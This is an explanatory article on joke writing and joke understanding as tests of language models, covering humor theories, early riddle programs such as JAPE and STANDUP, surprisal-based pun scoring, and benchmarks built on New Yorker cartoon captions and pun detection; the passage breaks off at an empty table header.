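# Joke writing as a test of reasoning and creativity in language models

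## How a joke works and how a language model writes one

A joke is a short text or remark meant to amuse an audience. Most jokes that people retell have a setup, which leads the audience to one interpretation, and a punchline at the end, which forces a second one. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over.

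Researchers have built joke-writing programs since the early 1990s, in a field called computational humor. Since chatbots became widely available, people have commonly complained that language models write weak jokes. They often take this as evidence that the models cannot plan ahead, have no idea what a listener is thinking, or only repeat what they have read. Whether weak jokes support these claims depends on how jokes work and how the models write them.

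### A riddle with two readings

In the riddle "What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true? Dogma," the question is the setup and the word "dogma" is the punchline. The riddle comes from Phunny, a set of 350 puns that Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper named after it.

The setup has an animal reading and a word reading. On the animal reading, "dog" means the pet, and the question asks for a kind of dog, as "What do you call a dog that herds sheep?" would. On the word reading, "dog" is just the letters d-o-g and "incontrovertibly true" is a clue of the sort found in crosswords, so the question asks for a word that starts with "dog" and means something held to be beyond dispute. Listeners begin with the animal reading because questions of this form usually ask about the thing they mention. "Dogma" makes no sense there and fits the word reading well. (The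 word comes from Greek and has no historical connection with dogs, which helps to keep the word reading out of sight.)

The animal reading has a problem, though, because a dog can't be true in the way a statement can. An attentive listener knows something is wrong with that reading before hearing the answer, and theories of humor differ over how to interpret this.

### Incongruity and its resolution

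Incongruity-resolution is the theory that humor comes from noticing a mismatch and then finding a reading that makes sense of it. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie tried to state it precisely enough to program, and in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (1999) he showed that people were using the name for at least two accounts.

He called one of them surprise disambiguation. The setup has an obvious meaning and a hidden one, and the punchline conflicts with the obvious meaning but fits the hidden one. The other account is a two-stage model by Jerry Suls, in which the setup needs no hidden meaning. The punchline seems not to follow from the setup until the listener finds a rule that makes it follow. Suls's example is a man on trial for armed robbery who hears the jury acquit him and asks whether he can keep the money. The story isn't ambiguous, and the listener only has to see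 that a guilty man would ask that.

The dogma riddle fits both accounts. In surprise disambiguation, the animal is the obvious meaning and the word is the hidden one. In Suls's account, the listener needs a rule such as "the name for an X with some property can be any word that begins with X and means that property", and the answer follows from that rule.

The riddle does not fit the assumption, shared by both accounts, that the audience notices nothing odd until the punchline. Scholars have disagreed over this kind of case for decades. Ritchie describes three incompatible analyses of a riddle about a cookie that cries because its mother has been "a wafer so long". In the first, listeners hear "wafer" and then "away for". In the second, they hear the two in the opposite order. The third counts three separate incongruities, one of which is that cookies do not cry. Some oddity can also remain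 after the resolution. For example, there is still no such thing as a true dog once the dogma riddle is over. Scholars therefore disagree about whether a joke has to resolve its incongruity or only contain one. In a later paper, *Variants of Incongruity Resolution*, Ritchie still found the terms "incongruity" and "resolution" unclear.

### Scripts, and six ways for jokes to differ

The linguist Victor Raskin offered a stricter formulation in 1985, based on scripts. A script is a bundle of knowledge about a situation, such as what normally happens on a visit to the doctor. As Krikmann (2006) explains in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, Raskin held that a joke's text must fit two different scripts, fully or in part, and that the scripts must be opposed. In Raskin's favorite example, a patient with bronchitis asks in a whisper if the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty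 wife whispers back that he is not, and tells the patient to come right in. The whispering fits both a sick man and a secret lover, but her invitation makes sense only in the lover script.

The dogma riddle has two scripts, naming a kind of dog and naming a doctrine. "Dog" belongs to the animal script, and its letters also appear in "dogma". "Incontrovertibly true" fits doctrines fully but hardly fits dogs, so this is a case of partial fit. The opposition between possible and impossible is on Raskin's list of typical oppositions, but it is weaker here than the one between doctor and lover. Critics object to this looseness. Oring (2019), in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, argued that nobody had adequately defined script opposition or overlap, and that the two are not sufficient. Krikmann adds that Raskin's formal rules break down at the decisive step, when the listener has to use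 general knowledge of the world to move from the failed script to the right one.

In 1991, Raskin and his student Salvatore Attardo extended the idea into the General Theory of Verbal Humor. It describes any joke by six "knowledge resources", which range from script opposition, the most abstract, to wording, the least abstract.

| Knowledge resource | What it covers | In the dogma riddle |
|---|---|---|
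| Script opposition | The two conflicting situations | Naming a kind of dog, naming a doctrine |
| Logical mechanism | The playful reasoning that links them | A word that starts with "dog" must name a dog |
| Situation | The people, objects and events | A dog with an impossible property |
| Target | Whoever the joke mocks | Nobody |
| Narrative strategy | The form of the text | Question and answer |
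| Language | The exact wording | "Dogma" cannot change; the clue could |

The logical mechanism in the table is close to Attardo's general account of puns, in which listeners half-seriously treat words that sound alike as if they must be related in meaning. The mechanism also explains why the riddle does not work in French, where a dog is a *chien* and a dogma is a *dogme*.

Attardo and Raskin meant the six resources as a way to compare jokes, and said explicitly that they were not a model of how people write them. The theory predicts that jokes differing only in wording will seem nearly the same, and that jokes with different script oppositions will seem furthest apart. Willibald Ruch and colleagues tested this by asking 534 people to rate how similar pairs of jokes were. Language, narrative strategy and target came out in the predicted order. The three more abstract resources did not, because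 changing the situation made two jokes seem about as different as changing the script opposition did. The theory is therefore useful as a checklist but unreliable for measuring how new a joke is.

### Benign violation

In *Benign Violations* (2010), the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed that people laugh when they see something as a violation of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as harmless or acceptable. They argued that incongruity alone is not enough, since accidentally killing someone you love is incongruous but not funny.

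In one of their five studies, 73 people read about a man who either snorted or buried his father's ashes, while an observer who did not know the hypothesis watched their faces. Of those who could see the behavior as both wrong and acceptable, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest. All five studies concern moral breaches, so they provide little direct evidence about wordplay. McGraw extended the idea to puns in an interview for Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), saying that a pun breaks one rule of language and keeps another. The dogma riddle breaks the rule that a question about a dog gets an answer about a dog, but keeps the rule that an answer must match its description. Hardly anyone cares much about the broken rule, which may be why such riddles tend to get a groan.

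Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, found that scholars use "incongruity" in at least four senses (surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation). They argued from six studies that none of these separates funny experiences from unfunny ones as well as benign violation does. Defenders of incongruity-resolution can reply that an accidental death isn't funny because no second reading makes sense of it. That could explain why tragedies aren't funny, but the last chapter of a detective novel also resolves a mismatch, and readers do not usually laugh at it.

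The deeper disagreement is over whether funniness depends on the audience. Raskin wanted linguistic conditions that would make a text funny regardless of who hears it, while McGraw and Warren think it depends on the audience's own norms. When they told students about a church that raffled off an expensive car, 92% of those who never went to church were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. If they are right, nobody can judge whether a joke is good from the text alone, and a writer needs some idea of who the audience is.

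### How a language model produces a joke

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called next-token prediction, generates a joke's words in reading order, so a model writing out the dogma riddle produces "incontrovertibly true" before "dogma".

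Sampling temperature controls how often a language model picks unlikely words. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that only two words are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Temperature 1 leaves these unchanged, while 0.5 raises the more likely word to 94% and 2 lowers it to 67%. Near zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Cocchieri and colleagues used greedy decoding when models had to solve riddles and temperature 1 when they had to write new ones. A high temperature doesn't necessarily make jokes funnier, because it makes senseless unlikely words more likely along with apt ones.

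A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the question about the dog, it may supply an answer, or it may carry on with six more riddles, as a joke website would. Developers turn a base model into an assistant that answers requests by training it further on examples of good answers and, often, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. This post-training changes the probabilities again, including those of every joke the model might tell, so anyone writing about "what language models find likely" needs to specify which kind of model they mean.

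Many recent assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can plan a riddle explicitly by listing words that begin with "dog", choosing "dogma", and looking for a definition before it writes the riddle. Without written reasoning, a model that sets up a good punchline has either recalled the joke, arrived at it by chance, or represented the coming word internally while it wrote the setup, which researchers call latent planning.

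### Surprise in bits

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a model:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | context)

Here *p*(word | context) is the probability that the model gives the word, based on the text so far. Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/1000 has a surprisal of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, and a word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0.

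Surprise clearly matters to jokes. Giora (1991) called it a seemingly necessary part of jokes built on ambiguity. Ritchie's paper includes a line by the comedian Arnold Brown, who remembers the excitement when his family was the first in the street to have cordless pyjamas. Nearly everyone expects a telephone after "cordless".

But surprise alone does not make a joke funny. If the riddle ended with "teaspoon" and a model gave that word one chance in a million, its surprisal would be about 20 bits, twice that of the 1-in-1000 word, but the riddle would no longer work. "Teaspoon" conflicts with the animal reading just as "dogma" does, but no other reading makes sense of it. Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* describes researchers making this kind of change to real puns. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", they replaced the last word with "wyvern", the name of another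 winged monster, which does not sound like "drag on". An apparently random word can still work when the setup gives a reason for it. In an old riddle that Krikmann quotes, "Fish!" is the answer to how many surrealists it takes to screw in a light bulb.

Training a language model lowers its average surprisal on real text. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) argue in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of the field, that an objective favoring likely text works against the incongruity that humor needs. This argument has some force for ordinary prose but is weaker for jokes, because a word's probability depends on its context and the training text is full of riddles. "Dogma" is unlikely after a paragraph about pets. After "What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?" a good model may give it a fairly high probability, and a model trained on that riddle may give it a probability close to 1. A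 person hearing the riddle for the first time can still be surprised by an answer that was likely for the model.

### What a joke could be evidence of

A joke-writing test treats a language model's jokes as evidence of an ability, such as planning. If writing a good new joke requires planning, then one such joke would show that its writer plans. A bad joke would be much weaker evidence that its writer can't plan, since a writer who plans well can still have poor taste or misjudge the audience.

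A punning riddle suggests that its writer planned ahead, because the question comes before the punchline. Most questions of the form "What do you call a dog that...?" have no punning answer, so a writer who reaches one probably chose the punchline first. But a model could also produce such a joke without planning, by repeating one from its training text or by making hundreds of attempts from which a person keeps the best.

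The writer needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes, expects or wants, to know that the listener will start with the animal reading and miss the word reading. But the riddle's stock form may mislead listeners on its own, even if the writer hasn't thought about them.

A joke is evidence of originality only if the model could not simply have remembered it. Judging originality also requires deciding how different a joke must be to count as new. For example, "What do you call a cat that blocks vision? Cataract" has exactly the same logical mechanism as the dogma riddle but shares no joke word with it.

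## Joke programs before large language models

The "dogma" and "cataract" riddles use the same mechanism with different words, so a programmer can automate that mechanism. The researchers who built the first joke programs wrote the rules by hand, so it is possible to trace where each part of a joke came from, which is much harder with a language model.

The best documented of the early programs is JAPE (Joke Analysis and Production Engine), which Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie built at the University of Edinburgh. In her doctoral thesis, *Machine humour*, Binsted (1996) remarked that people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence once computers played it well, and often named a sense of humor instead. She wanted to show that humor was not so mysterious either. She had the program write riddles rather than understand them because writing takes much less knowledge. The program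 can build riddles from the facts it already has, whereas understanding jokes requires whatever facts the next joke happens to depend on.

### What went into JAPE

*A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation* (Binsted and Ritchie) describes in full JAPE-1, the first version of the riddle program JAPE. Its riddles all end in a familiar phrase, such as "spring cabbage", in which at least one word has a second meaning or sounds like another word.

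The program has a dictionary with a separate entry for each meaning of a word. Each entry has labeled slots for information such as the word's class, its synonyms and what it typically does. A separate list pairs words that sound the same, and also pairs different meanings of a single spelling. Six schemas specify which word of the phrase to reinterpret and which dictionary entries to use in describing the result. Fourteen templates supply the wording, as in "What do you call a ___ that ___?" The templates aren't funny in themselves, and the same wording could be used to ask a serious question about firefighters.

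To avoid slipping jokes into the dictionary by accident, Binsted and Ritchie had ten volunteers who did not know the program write the 80 entries. This kept the definitions fairly neutral, but the choice of words was less neutral. Binsted and Ritchie first picked the sound-alikes, then added common phrases containing at least one of them, so they chose each phrase because it might make a pun.

### One riddle by hand

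The worked example in their paper uses "woolly jumper", which is British English for a woolen sweater. These are the relevant entries, slightly simplified:

| Entry | What the dictionary holds |
|---|---|
| woolly | describes sheep; synonym "fuzzy" |
| jumper (the garment) | warm clothing; synonym "sweater" |
| jumper (one that jumps) | describes kangaroos; leaps |

JAPE-1 then goes through seven steps.

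1. It picks a phrase from the dictionary, here "woolly jumper".
2. It picks a schema that the phrase fits. This one keeps the first word and reinterprets the second.
3. It puts "woolly" and the garment "jumper" into the schema.
4. It looks up the garment in the list of sound-alikes and finds the other "jumper". The phrase now also means something woolly that jumps.
5. It picks a template, "What do you get when you cross ___ with ___?" The template determines which dictionary slots can fill the blanks.
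6. It looks up what "woolly" describes and gets a sheep, then looks up what the second "jumper" describes and gets a kangaroo. The question asks for a cross between the two, and the answer is "A woolly jumper."
7. It checks that no word has turned up twice by accident, which would give "What do you get when you cross a sheep and a jumper?", and that the result is not a sensible question with a sensible answer.

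With another template, step 6 gives "What do you call a sheep that can leap?" and the same punchline.

This riddle was already in a children's joke book, as were similar versions of some others that JAPE-1 produced. Four of the people who judged the program's output said they already knew its riddle about the murderer with fiber (a "cereal killer"). The program had no jokes stored in it. Two writers working in the same language can find the same pun independently, so a match with an existing joke does not prove copying.

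### What the judges thought

JAPE-1 produced 188 riddles from the volunteers' entries. Binsted and Ritchie report in *An implemented model of punning riddles* that 14 adults scored them from 0 to 5, with two judges for each riddle, and the average was 1.5. Nine riddles got a 5 from one judge, but in every case the other judge gave a 2 or less. Scores depended heavily on the template. Judges did not accept "What do you use to hit a waiting line? A pool queue" as a joke, but they gave "What kind of line has sixteen balls? A pool queue" an average of 2.

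The second version, JAPE-2, drew on WordNet, a large general-purpose dictionary database, and Binsted tested it more carefully. At a science festival in Edinburgh, 122 children, most aged 8 to 11, each read and listened to 20 short texts without being told that a computer had written any of them. The children said whether each text was a joke and how funny it was.

| Source of the text | Texts | Judged a joke | Funniness (1 to 5) |
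|---|---|---|---|
| JAPE-2 | 100 | 60% | 3.14 |
| Published joke books | 60 | 81% | 3.57 |
| Sensible question and answer | 20 | 20% | 2.90 |
| Random question and answer | 20 | 23% | 2.95 |

(The funniness column counts only ratings from children who had called the text a joke, which is why the non-jokes do so well in it.)

Children rated a JAPE riddle the funniest of the 200 texts: "What's the difference between leaves and a car? One you brush and rake ..." Every child who rated it called it a joke, and its ratings averaged 4.33. At the other end of the ratings was "What do you call a lenient shelter? A lax deduction", a rhyme on "tax deduction" that about one child in ten considered a joke.

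The two sets of texts had been selected differently. Where JAPE had produced more texts than Binsted needed, she took those with the most familiar and easily pictured words, while writers and editors had already chosen the jokes in the books. When she narrowed JAPE's texts further, to the 20 with the most familiar, concrete words, they were judged to be jokes 72% of the time, against 80% for the texts from the books. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with only 20 JAPE texts could easily miss a real gap of that size.

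*Evaluating humorous properties of texts* (Ritchie, Munro and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the children's ratings and found that agreement between them was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.053 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By its count, the children had called 56% of JAPE's texts jokes, 61% of the published ones, and nearly half of the non-jokes. These figures conflict with the thesis, which lists a score for every text and has no sensible non-joke above 42%. The 2008 paper does not explain the difference. The thesis seems more reliable, since anyone can check its averages against the list, but the size of JAPE's lead over the non-jokes is less certain than the table suggests.

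### Bigger dictionaries and other kinds of joke

STANDUP (System To Augment Non-speakers Dialogue Using Puns) turned JAPE's method into software for children with impaired speech. *A practical application of computational humour* (Ritchie, Manurung and colleagues, 2007) describes its eleven schemas, which were written by hand, like JAPE's. The program uses a pronunciation dictionary to match words that sound similar but not identical, so "computer screen" leads to "What do you call a shout with a window? A computer scream." Nine children with cerebral palsy tried the software. They enjoyed it and retold the jokes to their parents, though one older boy complained about the quality of the jokes.

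Much of the team's work went into keeping bad riddles out. An early version described "a double baker" as "a cross between a coach and a trained worker". A baker is a trained worker, so the dictionary link is correct, but hardly anyone who hears "trained worker" thinks of a baker. The team blocked the most abstract words, but couldn't find a good rule for how close a description has to be to the word it describes. They also compiled a list of offensive words, but a teacher still objected to "What do you call a queer rabbit? A funny bunny", in which every word had an innocent meaning in the dictionary.

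Other programs wrote different kinds of jokes. HAHAcronym, by Oliviero Stock and Carlo Strapparava, made amusing acronyms. The programmers set the rule that initials must match, and the program looked for words that fit. In 2013 Saša Petrović and David Matthews automated jokes of the form "I like my X like I like my Y, Z". They supplied the sentence and the idea of what makes a good choice of words, and the program found the three words by measuring how similar and how uncommon words are.

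### Scoring a pun by surprisal

The pun generator in He, Peng and Liang (2019), in *Pun Generation with Surprise*, starts from a pair of sound-alikes. In "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut", the pun word is "hare" and the alternative word is "hair". Next to "cut", a reader expects "hair". "Hare" makes sense only because of the greyhound at the start of the sentence. He and colleagues proposed that good puns have this contrast, and measured it with a language model:

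*S*(*c*) = −log [ *p*(pun word | *c*) / *p*(alternative word | *c*) ]

Here *c* is the context, and *S* is the surprisal of the pun word minus the surprisal of the alternative. They compute it once for the two words on either side of the pun (*S*local) and once for the whole sentence (*S*global). The score is

*S*ratio = *S*local / *S*global

or −1 if either value is negative. Suppose that a model finds "hair" 1,024 times as likely as "hare" when it is given only the neighboring words, and 32 times as likely when it is given the whole sentence. With logarithms to base 2, *S*local is 10 bits, *S*global is 5 bits, and the score is 2. If a man had stopped for the hare cut, the rest of the sentence would give "hare" no help, and the score would be about 1.

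On 130 sentences rated by people, the score separated puns from ordinary sentences, and its rank correlation with funniness was 0.46. It also separated puns from the same sentences with the alternative word put back. But among the puns alone the correlation was 0.26, which was not statistically significant, and on a second set of puns it was 0.08. The only measure that tracked funniness among puns was distinctiveness, meaning that different words support the two readings. *A Unified Framework for Pun Generation with Humor Principles* (2022) later introduced a generator that uses both distinctiveness and surprise.

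He and colleagues concluded that the score was not good enough for writing puns, so their generator follows a recipe instead. Given the pair "hair" and "hare", it finds an ordinary sentence with "hair" near the end, swaps in "hare", and replaces a noun or pronoun near the beginning with a word associated with hares. People accepted 31% of the results as puns, compared with 9% for an earlier neural generator and 79% for puns by human experts. The swap alone reached 27%, so most of the gain came from putting the wrong word into a familiar phrase. Foreshadowing it with an associated word, as the theory requires, added little. The sentences were often clumsy, as in "That's because negotiator got my car back to me in one peace." The program found the sentence and the associated word, using a word pair and recipe supplied by the researchers.

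### The argument from templates

JAPE's riddle about the leaves and the car scored higher than every joke from the joke books. JAPE produced it using a hand-compiled list of which verbs go with which nouns, and had no model of a listener. STANDUP's developers had to drop that type of riddle because they saw no clear way to compile such a list on a large scale.

JAPE chose its ending first, as a person planning a punning riddle probably would, but only because Binsted and Ritchie wrote the steps in that order. The program could not have planned anything else. Binsted and Ritchie planned the joke and thought about the audience when they designed the schemas, so the riddle is evidence of their abilities more than the program's.

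Programmers don't write schemas into a language model, but it may learn something like them from the thousands of riddles in its training text. A single good riddle from a model therefore shows little about whether it can plan or think about an audience. A set of jokes of different kinds is better evidence. A large number of jokes is not enough, since STANDUP can generate millions of riddles but, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge, creates no new types.

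Requests the developers did not foresee are also more informative. JAPE could not take a topic from the user. STANDUP let a child choose a topic or a word, but it could not have turned the riddle into a limerick without new programming. A tester who makes up an odd constraint on the spot can be fairly confident that the developers had not written a template for it.

JAPE's riddles scored well below the jokes in joke books on average, although its best riddle beat them all. He and colleagues' generator produced a pun rated funnier than the expert's for about one word pair in ten. Showing only the best jokes can make either program look as good as a human writer. A fair test therefore needs the whole batch or a random sample, and a count of the attempts behind any joke that a person selected.

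## Understanding a joke

JAPE could write riddles but could not interpret other people's. Language models can attempt both. Their understanding is easier to test than their writing, because a question about an existing joke can have a right answer. Researchers have tested understanding with several kinds of question, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four abilities

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) includes a test question with two captions for a cartoon of a hot dog vendor on top of a pyramid. In one, the speaker says that of course the hot dog is kosher, "who do you think built this place?" In the other, he admits that the grill marks could pass for hieroglyphs.

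Recognizing the kosher line as a joke means telling it apart from an honest answer about food. Matching it to the cartoon means picking it out from captions written for other cartoons, and the words "built this place" might be enough for that. Explaining it also requires knowing that kosher food follows Jewish dietary law, that the Bible describes the Israelites as slaves in Egypt, and that people often wrongly credit those slaves with building the pyramids. Ranking means telling which of the two captions readers found funnier, a task called pairwise comparison.

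People can laugh at the kosher line without being able to explain it, and even someone who can explain both captions perfectly may have no idea which one readers preferred.

### The New Yorker caption contest

In 2022 Google's researchers published joke explanations by PaLM, their new large language model. They gave examples but no score, so readers could see that the model sometimes explained a joke well but not how often.

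Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, built a test with scores out of a contest in *The New Yorker*. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and readers send in their own. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. The dataset covers 14 years of contests and 704 cartoons, and has three tasks:

- In matching, a model gets five captions that were all finalists, but only one of them for this cartoon. Guessing gives 20%.
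- In ranking, it gets a finalist and a weaker entry for the same cartoon. Guessing gives 50%.
- In explanation, it writes a few sentences on why the caption is funny. Judges then choose between that text and a researcher's, without knowing which is which.

One cartoon shows people with enormous coffee mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A reader has to notice the size of the mugs and work out how much milk they would need. The weaker entry in the ranking task, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", fits the picture too.

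Among models that worked from the images, CLIP had the best score on matching, at 62%. CLIP measures how well a text fits an image, and it had been trained further on the contest. People scored 94%, but only three were tested, two of whom co-wrote the paper while the third was familiar with the project. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reached 84.5%, but it worked from descriptions that people had written, so it didn't have to interpret the drawings.

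Judges preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were about the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says he is no fan of modern architecture. GPT-4 took the modern architecture to be the hole rather than the cave. In an earlier round against GPT-3, an older model, the human explanations won 88% of the time, so the gap was closing quickly. The judges often disagreed with one another, and some of their choices may have been based on style.

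Hessel and colleagues also trained a model on the captions alone, with no information about the cartoons. It scored 19% on matching, which is no better than guessing. But it picked out the caption that the magazine's editors had made a finalist 64.5% of the time, about as often as the three people, who could see the cartoons (64.6%). The model had presumably learned how finalists tend to be worded. When a reader vote had decided which caption was better, people were right 84% of the time and the model 59%.

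*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) grades explanations of jokes against a checklist, to measure understanding a joke separately from liking it. For a cartoon of a politician addressing woodland animals with the line "As a weasel, I need your vote", an explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has two meanings here. A language model checks each point. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the points and other leading models of early 2025 about 80%, though no model got above 60% on a harder subset. The grading model was somewhat lenient, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

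Narad and colleagues also found that training a model to reason about mathematics and science improved its explanations of jokes, even when the training covered nothing else. Understanding jokes of this kind seems to depend largely on general reasoning. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with a larger thinking budget.

### Teaching a model to reason about cartoons

Incongruity-resolution theory suggests first finding what is odd about the scene, then finding the reading that makes sense of it. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models to follow these steps. They started with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that accept images, and trained them in three stages.

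1. The model learned to continue text about cartoon humor, mostly transcripts of podcasts on the caption contest, along with commentaries, books on caption writing and some general text.
2. It learned to imitate 5,163 step-by-step analyses of matching and ranking questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, wrote them from descriptions of the cartoons. Its instructions could include the right answer, so some of the analyses are arguments for a conclusion supplied in advance. GPT-4o then reworded them to sound as if the writer were looking at the picture.
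3. It practiced on the same questions and received a reward for each attempt. The model wrote three answers per question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward in the third stage was

*R* = 0.4*A* + 0.2*F* + [*A* = 1] × (0.2*P* + 0.2*S*)

*A* is 1 if the chosen caption is correct and 0 otherwise, and *F* measures whether the model follows the required format. *P* measures perception, with an LLM judge checking the model's reasoning against up to ten facts about the cartoon. *S* measures style, with the judge looking for everyday phrasing, good punctuation, wordplay, metaphor and a punchline at the end. The bracket equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a correct and well-formatted answer that mentions eight of ten facts and meets three of the five style criteria earns 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.88. A wrong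 answer can earn at most 0.2, however good the model's reasoning is.

The judge applies the style term to the caption that the model selects, which a contest entrant wrote. The term counts only when the model selects the correct caption. Each question has only one, so two correct answers to the same question should get about the same style score. It is hard to see what a model could learn from that. When Vural and colleagues added style to a reward based only on accuracy and format, the smallest model's ranking score rose by less than half a point.

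They call the finished models IRS. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest IRS model, which has 72 billion parameters, and for the people and models they compared it with. The last two columns show results on harder ranking tests modeled on work by Kuan Lok Zhou and colleagues (2025). These tests pair captions by their rank in the readers' vote, such as one from the top 10 with one ranked around 1,000th.

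| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 vs. about 1,000th | 30s vs. 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before training | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| IRS-72B | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

IRS-72B scores 13 points higher than o3 on ranking but 14 points lower on matching. Its errors suggest why the results differ. Vural and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them by cause. It attributed 81 of 92 matching errors to misreading the picture, but only 18 of 92 ranking errors. The most common cause of ranking errors was misreading the joke.

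They also suggest that o3 may have been trained on more of *The New Yorker*. But if o3 had memorized published finalists, it should also have done well on ranking, where the right answer is a finalist too.

For the smallest model, the second stage alone, which imitates written analyses, raised matching from 43% to 47%, while the third stage alone raised it to 57%. These results don't support Vural and colleagues' claim that most of the improvement comes from the second stage. On ranking, the model reached 64% with all three stages and no more than 59% with any smaller combination. Using all three stages therefore seems to help with ranking, but each figure comes from a single run and could be off by about five points in either direction.

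### Two odd human scores

The non-experts in the table scored 53% on matching, while the three people tested by Hessel and colleagues scored 94%. Both groups could see the cartoons and chose from five captions. This 41-point gap is wider than the one between o3 and Qwen before Qwen's extra training.

Two of the three people in the earlier group had helped build the dataset, so they may have seen some of the cartoons before, and they had good reason to try hard. The later group were unpaid volunteers, graduate students from the researchers' own group, who answered 15 questions per task. Most of the researchers work in Turkey, and they acknowledge that the contest's humor is centered on the United States, but they do not report the students' first languages. Neither group's score is a good estimate of how a regular reader of the magazine would do.

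This matters for the paper's main claim, that IRS-72B ranks captions better than non-experts do. Its 76.1% is higher than the students' 65.6%. But the three people in the earlier test got 64.6% when editors had chosen the better caption and 83.7% when readers had, and IRS-72B's score falls between the two.

It is also odd that the expert scored 100% on ordinary ranking but 40% on the hardest test. Vural and colleagues attribute this to a difference in taste, since professionals value originality and craft while the crowd likes jokes that are easy to get. That may be part of the reason, but the captions may also be too close in quality to tell apart reliably. A contest typically draws about 6,000 different captions, so one ranked in the 30s and one ranked in the 300s are both in roughly the top 5%. All the scores on the hardest test fall between 40% and 55%, and most are about what guessing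 would give.

The expert's 40% may be due to chance. If the expert also answered 15 questions per task, 40% is 6 right answers, and someone flipping a coin would get 6 or fewer about 30% of the time. The perfect score is also less impressive on so few questions, since a person who is right nine times out of ten would get all 15 right about one time in five. The expert also belongs to the research team and has long professional experience with such captions, and could have remembered which ones the magazine printed even without access to the answers during the test.

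### Wordplay or a familiar sentence

Every caption in the contest is meant to be a joke, so the contest can't test whether a model can tell a joke from something that only looks like one. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) used puns to test this in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

On an established collection of puns and ordinary sentences, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 93. F1 combines precision (the share of sentences labeled as puns that are puns) with recall (the share of puns the model finds), and 100 is perfect. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on part of the same collection, scored 92.5. The researchers then wrote or gathered 128 puns and turned each into a similar sentence without a pun. On this second set, GPT-4o scored 87 and RoBERTa scored 64. Answering "pun" every time would score 67, so RoBERTa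 had learned almost nothing about puns that carried over to new sentences.

It had probably learned the collection's surface patterns. Many of the puns follow a formula, as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Of the 173 test sentences that used one of six such formulas, 171 were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore made a balanced set, with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each formula. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but the same sentence ending in "chaotic" is not. Every model's precision dropped by 15 to 21 points on this set. By these figures, DeepSeek-R1 labeled roughly four in ten of the non-puns as puns, and GPT-4o about one in five. Both did much better than a program that only recognized the formula, but the formula clearly influenced them.

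The hardest test used 200 puns, each damaged in four ways. Besides the "wyvern" version that Cardiff University described, the fairy-tale pun had versions ending in "prolong" (a synonym of "drag on"), "brag gone" (which sounds similar) and "tick" (a random word). GPT-4o was the best model overall, yet it correctly rejected only 33% of the sound-alike versions and 59% of the synonym versions. All the models rejected more than 80% of ordinary sentences without puns.

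Some of these labels are debatable. A listener might hear "drag on" in "brag gone" and call it a bad pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that language experts have not fully checked the examples. The error is clearer with "prolong", which has only one meaning in that sentence. GPT-4o still called about four in ten such sentences puns.

The models also explained puns that weren't there. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 wrong answers from each of three models. Of GPT-4o's, 66 claimed a meaning that the rest of the sentence did not support, and 50 paired words that do not sound enough alike. Sound is hard for language models because they work with written tokens. In *PunGraph*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a small model from 2024. They wrote words in phonetic symbols, divided the number of changes needed to turn one word into the other by the length of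 the longer, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. "Dragon" and "drag on" differ in one sound out of six, which gives 0.83. Many of the model's wrong answers had low scores, meaning the paired words did not sound alike. Small models improved when they could choose from a list of similar-sounding words, like the one JAPE had from the start.

*I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pictures with captions. One picture shows two pears holding hands, with the caption "We make a great pear." To make non-puns, the researchers either replaced the pun word with a plain description or swapped in an unrelated object, such as apples for the pears. The table covers puns on words that sound the same.

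| Model | Question | Puns accepted | Non-puns rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
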